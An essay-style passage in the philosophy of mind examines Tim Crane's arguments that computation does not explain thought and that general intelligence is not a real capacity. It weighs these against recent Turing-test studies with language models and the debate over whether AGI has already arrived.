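It is less clear that Crane needs Smith's account of judgment. The review's title echoes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn, which suggests that Crane has some sympathy with the idea that thinkers have to care about something. But a title is weak evidence, and Crane's argument about representation doesn't require ethical commitment, since even a thoroughly selfish person can believe, wrongly, that it's raining.

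Crane does not reject mechanism. In 2003 he called the essence of the mechanical view "very hard to reject", and said that the normative side of thought gives us no reason to deny that the mechanisms underlying thought are causal. In *The mechanical world picture* he adds that a science of the mind need not reduce to physics, even if the physical facts fix all the others. So he can say that we are mechanisms that think, while denying that anyone has explained thinking as computation.

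Dreyfus's claim about chess failed because it predicted that computers would be unable to do something they later did. Crane's claim that computation is not enough for understanding is safer because it makes no such prediction, but this also makes it harder to see what could count against it.

### What would show that a machine represents anything?

Functionalists hold that a state's causal role makes it a mental state, just as holding doors open makes something a doorstop, whatever its material. On this view, a robot believes that it is raining if it has a state that rain normally causes, and that leads it to fetch an umbrella when it also has the state that plays the role of wanting to stay dry. A full account would include many more connections, but once we had checked them all, no question would remain about whether the robot had the belief. Block's lookup table would fail this test,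 although it would pass a behavioural one.

Suppose, though, that the robot fetches its umbrella whenever it hears drumming on the roof, and one day squirrels make the noise. Has the robot wrongly concluded that it's raining, or rightly detected drumming? The functionalist can answer by looking at what it does next. If it looks out of the window, sees a dry street and puts the umbrella back, that is a good reason to say its earlier state was about rain.

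Crane can accept that putting the umbrella back is evidence that the robot's state is about rain without accepting that such behavior is what makes the state about rain. Putting the umbrella back corrects a mistake only if the robot had already represented the weather. A thermostat also reverses what it was doing when its reading changes, and we don't usually say that it has changed its mind. The functionalist will say that the robot's state has far more connections than the thermostat's, but they still have to show that adding connections eventually produces a state that can be mistaken. Crane thinks existing theories fail to show this.

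Crane's own view still allows for evidence, because something can be basic and have detectable effects. Classical physics doesn't explain electric charge in terms of anything else, but physicists can measure it because they know the laws that connect it with what they observe. On the mechanical view, there should likewise be something like laws of psychology. Crane can therefore think that legs and ears matter without defining representation in terms of them. They would let a machine act on how it takes the world to be, and find out if it was wrong.

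We know such laws only from people and animals, and in a machine the same effects may have a different cause, as they may with conversation. Crane's 1998 paper adds a further difficulty. It says that asking whether a creature has intentionality is the same kind of question as asking what it is like to be that creature, though it allows that there may be primitive forms of intentionality with only a remote connection to conscious life. If having thoughts in the full sense requires a point of view, we would need evidence that the robot has one, and checking its wiring and when it takes an umbrella may not provide it.

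Unlike the functionalist, Crane doesn't have to explain how causal roles make error possible. But he has no test that would settle a disputed case, whereas the functionalist offers a definite one. I think this is a real disadvantage of his view, but not a reason to think it false, since there may be facts about minds that we have no sure way of finding out.

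## Chatbots that pass the test, and Crane's case against "intelligence"

Several machines have now passed the Turing test under rules close to Turing's own. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the test at the University of California San Diego with large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and usually trained further to converse and carry out tasks. They released their first results in 2025 and published a longer version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.

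According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, each judge chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that 126 undergraduates took part in the first study and 158 people from an online platform in the second. One version of the instructions said only that the model was in a Turing test, and the other gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang.

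With the persona, GPT-4.5 convinced the judges 73 per cent of the time and LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 per cent. Without it, they scored 36 and 38 per cent. ELIZA, the key-word program from the 1960s, scored 23 per cent, slightly more than the 21 per cent of GPT-4o, an older language model.

Whether a model passes depends on the standard. Even without a persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met Turing's forecast of at most 70 per cent correct verdicts, with judges right 64 per cent of the time about GPT-4.5 and 62 per cent about LLaMa. Jones and Bergen use a stricter standard, which requires that judges can't reliably tell the machine from the person. The two models met it only with the persona.

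Judges who couldn't tell GPT-4.5 from a person would pick it as the human about half the time, not 73 per cent of the time. These judges did detect a difference, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it, because GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a person better than the real people did. They tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human.

Jones and Bergen then gave 205 new participants fifteen minutes instead of five. GPT-5 scored 59 per cent and ELIZA fell to 17. LLaMa stayed at 56, so the extra time doesn't seem to have helped judges identify it.

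Bergen suspected that the models could act like people but couldn't work out for themselves what that would take. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested something close to this in Finland. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write its own instructions. The games were in Finnish and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on linguistic cues, such as colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right.

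Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the model would fail, which makes the result more impressive. But they counted the model as passing if the judges did not do significantly better than chance. With only 36 verdicts, the figures are compatible with judges who would be right about two times in three.

### What Crane's view implies about a pass

If thoughts are inner causes of what people say, as Crane holds, these results don't settle whether GPT-4.5 thinks. This is an inference from his general view, not his verdict on the experiment.

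The effect of the persona supports the inference. A few instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score, and nobody supposes that they turned an unthinking machine into a thinking one. A defender of the constitutive claim could fairly reply that thinking consists in being *able* to converse in the right way, and that the model had this ability before it received the instructions. But this reply makes failures hard to interpret, because GPT-4o's score of 21 per cent might also be due to the wrong instructions rather than a lack of ability.

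How well a pass supports the evidential claim depends on how easily an unthinking machine could do the same. ELIZA won nearly a quarter of its five-minute games, and almost nobody believes it thinks, so a single win is poor evidence. Winning 73 per cent of many games is much harder. But a model trained on vast amounts of human writing and told to sound like a shy young person has an obvious way to do so whether or not it thinks.

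Bergen says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Segersven and Henttonen treat it as a test of whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community. On either account, the models succeeded at a fairly specific task. Crane's recent talks on AI are about what follows from computers having tasks.

### The task argument

Crane (2024), in *What can philosophy tell us?*, slides for a conference in Vienna, considers the idea that AI has mastered Go and conversation, so that only artificial general intelligence (AGI) remains. AGI is supposed to be as open-ended as human intelligence. Crane answers that Go is still a game, and a game must have a goal. Recognising faces has a goal too, and so does responding to a prompt. Put together with his later talks, the argument runs roughly like this:

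1. Every computation has a specific task.
2. The task determines what counts as success and failure. Without a goal, nobody could train a machine or tell it that it had failed.
3. Nobody can say what the task of general intelligence is.
4. So no computation could have general intelligence as its task, and computational AGI is impossible.

In 2024 Crane left open whether nobody can state the goal because the question is deep and needs more research, or because it is a bad question. In later talks he gives the second answer. In *The Myth of Artificial General Intelligence*, a talk in Prague, Crane (2025) concludes that there can be no AGI, at least of the computational kind, and that intelligence, considered "as a psychological category", in one sense doesn't exist.

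In his 2026 lectures for the University of Lisbon, Crane explained further that "intelligence" is primarily an evaluative concept, which we use to classify exercises of cognitive capacities and not to pick out one capacity among others. For comparison, a leap and an apology can both be graceful, but a dancer has no faculty of grace that she uses for both. Similarly, someone can make an intelligent chess move and ask an intelligent question, but on Crane's view they are using only their abilities to play chess and follow a discussion.

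This helps explain the third step, since asking for the goal of general intelligence would be like asking for the goal of doing things well without saying which things. It also suggests why people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Crane observes that we already have it on some definitions, while on others it is far beyond our reach. If there is no capacity for the definitions to capture, each one just sets its own standard.

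In his Melbourne lecture, Crane therefore called it misguided to try to advance AI by replicating human intelligence. He thinks researchers should ask which tasks computers can perform.

But how we use the word isn't enough to establish the evaluative thesis. "Fit" is also a term of praise, for people who run upstairs without panting, but the condition of someone's heart and lungs explains why the same person can also swim and cycle. Some underlying condition might similarly explain intelligent performances.

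In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel give some reasons to doubt that it does. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that people have various more specific intellectual abilities. They also point out that language models can beat the human average on IQ tests, which doesn't show that the models can cope with as wide a range of real situations as people can. Even if people with high scores tend to have broader abilities, a machine with a high score may not.

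### One training task, many uses

Language models are a hard case for the task argument. In its main training, a model has one task, to predict the next piece of text, and its errors measure exactly how well it does this. That fits the argument's first two steps. But according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, ChatGPT could soon write essays and rap lyrics, do students' homework and produce convincing peer reviews of scientific papers. The leading models of late 2026 often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved mathematical theorems that had been open for decades.

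In his slides, Crane lists ChatGPT as a special-purpose machine, alongside the chess computer Deep Blue, and gives responding to a prompt as an example of something with a goal. But people can use a prompt to ask for almost anything they can put into words. If responding to prompts is specific enough to be a task, then responding well to whatever situation comes up seems to be one too, which would make the third step false. If it is too open-ended to be a task, ChatGPT is a computer without a specific task, and the first step is false.

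Crane's best answer is probably that each prompt sets its own task. A request for a sonnet and a request to repair a program have different standards of success, and the model carries out a different computation for each. This answer preserves the first three steps, but the conclusion no longer follows from them. If one machine can carry out many computations with different tasks, a general machine doesn't need a single task that covers them all.

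Computer science has had an example of this kind of generality since Turing's work in the 1930s. Kenny Easwaran, in a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, recalls that a universal Turing machine can do whatever any other Turing machine can do, if it receives a coded description of the other machine as an extra input. So a computer can be general even if each of its computations has a specific task. Easwaran doubts, however, that Turing would have applied the same idea to intelligence.

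The second step seems right, but the standard of success need not exist during training. A model that has learnt to predict text will continue a foolish argument foolishly if the writer would have done so. If someone then asks it to find the flaw, that request sets a new standard, which the model can meet or fail to meet. Similarly, nobody designed human beings to prove theorems, but we can still succeed or fail at proving them.

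Crane's conclusion is therefore weaker than it may sound. If there is no capacity called general intelligence, nobody can build a machine that has it, but people don't have it either. Crane seems willing to accept this, since he says in a sense there is nothing to replicate. But every cognitive task that people perform has a goal, or it wouldn't be a task, so the argument gives no reason to think a machine couldn't perform them all.

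Crane also applies the task argument to consciousness. The neuroscientist Christof Koch said in 2014 that a computer with the same circuitry as the brain would be conscious. Crane replies that this assumes everything the brain does is computational. If so, the processes that produce consciousness must have a goal. He asks whether consciousness is itself that goal, and what this could mean, or whether it is only a side effect. This is a good question, but the second possibility isn't absurd, since a processor gets warm whatever it is computing, even though producing heat isn't its task.

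### The claim that AGI is already here

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test.) They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They concede that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but say that we can recognise clear cases without one, such as that people have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.

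Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence that Chen and his colleagues use. The first, the level of the Turing test, includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires expert performance, such as winning a gold medal at an academic olympiad and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and his colleagues say that the best models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

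They barely engage with a view like Crane's. In a passage that Easwaran quotes on Daily Nous, they mention the view that general intelligence doesn't exist, even in humans. They call it coherent and interesting, but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". This is a poor reason, because most discussion of AI could rest on a mistake, and Crane thinks it does.

The calculator is a better argument against Crane. If we used "intelligent" only to grade performances, we should give a calculator top marks for arithmetic, yet we don't call it generally intelligent. It lacks range, and range seems to be a fact about what a thing can do, however we grade it. Crane can accept this, because a person with a wide range is one who can do many different things, and it doesn't follow that a further capacity explains them all.

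The choice of tasks also gives Crane some support. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, points out that Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then dismiss the demand for bodily skills as a bias towards humans. Someone who included tying shoelaces or walking through a crowded room would get a different answer about the same machines. The dispute then seems to be more about which tasks should count than about whether the machines have some capacity.

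Critics of the comment often share its main assumption. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that success at tasks isn't enough to show general intelligence, and that the comment confuses better and better statistical approximations with intelligence itself. Crane would presumably reply that there is no "intelligence itself" for the machines to lack. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, is closer to his position because it objects less to Chen and his colleagues' answer than to their question.

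Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with part of Crane's view. They think general intelligence isn't a unified capacity, and that no scale could rank people, dogs and language models without arbitrary choices. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, while an equally plausible formula might give it a very different score. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly any person would make.

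They don't conclude that general intelligence is impossible, however. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. This definition meets Crane's demand for goals without naming one overall goal. On their view, every mind is narrow in some ways. Humans, for example, can't sense electrical fields in water, and nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea.

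They describe the Turing test as a test of whether something speaks in an outwardly familiar way, which also fits Jones and Bergen's results. A machine with strange abilities has to hide some of them to pass, and GPT-4.5 did best when it imitated a young person with ordinary limitations. A pass is therefore poor evidence of the range of a machine's abilities, because the persona hides many of them.

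### Rapaport on the judge's response

In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compares the judge of a Turing test to the judge of a television cooking contest, whose own tastes help to decide who wins. He thinks the verdict depends on the judge's response, not on how the machine produces its answers. He concludes that whether we take a machine to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence "really is".

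This comparison suits Crane's account of intelligence fairly well, because calling an answer intelligent is grading it, as a cooking judge grades a dish. It doesn't suit thought, because a man's belief that it's raining doesn't depend on who is watching him pick up his umbrella, in the way that a dish's tastiness may depend on who is eating it. Rapaport deliberately uses one word, "Intelligent" with a capital letter, to cover thinking and understanding as well, so his comparison can't show that these also depend on the judge.

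Rapaport doesn't want us to trust chatbots. He says they pass the Turing test with credulous judges, who take their answers at face value, but not with expert judges, who probe for weaknesses. He lists eighteen things a fully intelligent system should be able to do, including making its own plans and caring about truth, and thinks current models can't do many of them. He admits the list may become outdated quickly. Coding agents can already plan and carry out long jobs once someone starts them.

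He also has a good reply to people who say that a language model only predicts the next word. One could equally say that a man writing an essay is only firing neurons, when he is doing both. The reply matters for Crane's first step because it means that predicting text need not be the only task a model performs.

According to Rapaport, AI will fall short of complete success only if someone can show that an essential part of cognition isn't computable, with consciousness as a possible exception, and nobody has shown this. The task argument doesn't show it either, because it doesn't identify anything specific that people can do and computers can't.

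### Does the behavioural criterion come back?

Crane wants us to ask which cognitive tasks computers can perform. The natural way to find out is to give them the tasks and see how they do. But that is a behavioural criterion, and Crane himself holds that no such criterion can show whether something thinks.

Performance shows whether a machine has succeeded only if we already know what its task is. Suppose a mother plays chess with her young son and loses. If she was trying to win, she failed, but if she was trying to encourage him, she may have succeeded. Her moves would be the same in both cases, so they don't tell us which she was trying to do. Similarly, GPT-4.5's mistakes were failures if its task was to give correct answers, but they helped it pass as human. To know whether they were failures, we have to look at its instructions and training, which Turing's judge can't see.

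The answer is only partial, because some tasks differ in what they require. A machine wins at chess if it makes legal moves that lead to checkmate, whatever goes on inside it. But a machine might answer every question about the burnt hamburger correctly, and on Crane's view we could still ask whether it understood the story. So if his "cognitive tasks" include understanding, performance can't settle which of them computers can do. Performance can settle it if the tasks are all like winning at chess, but that won't show whether computers think.

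Crane calls his question more tractable than the one about intelligence. He is right, largely because we can test what machines do. Turing also replaced an unclear question with a testable one. Someone who wants to know whether GPT-4.5 understood anything its judges typed could object that Crane, like Turing, has changed the subject.
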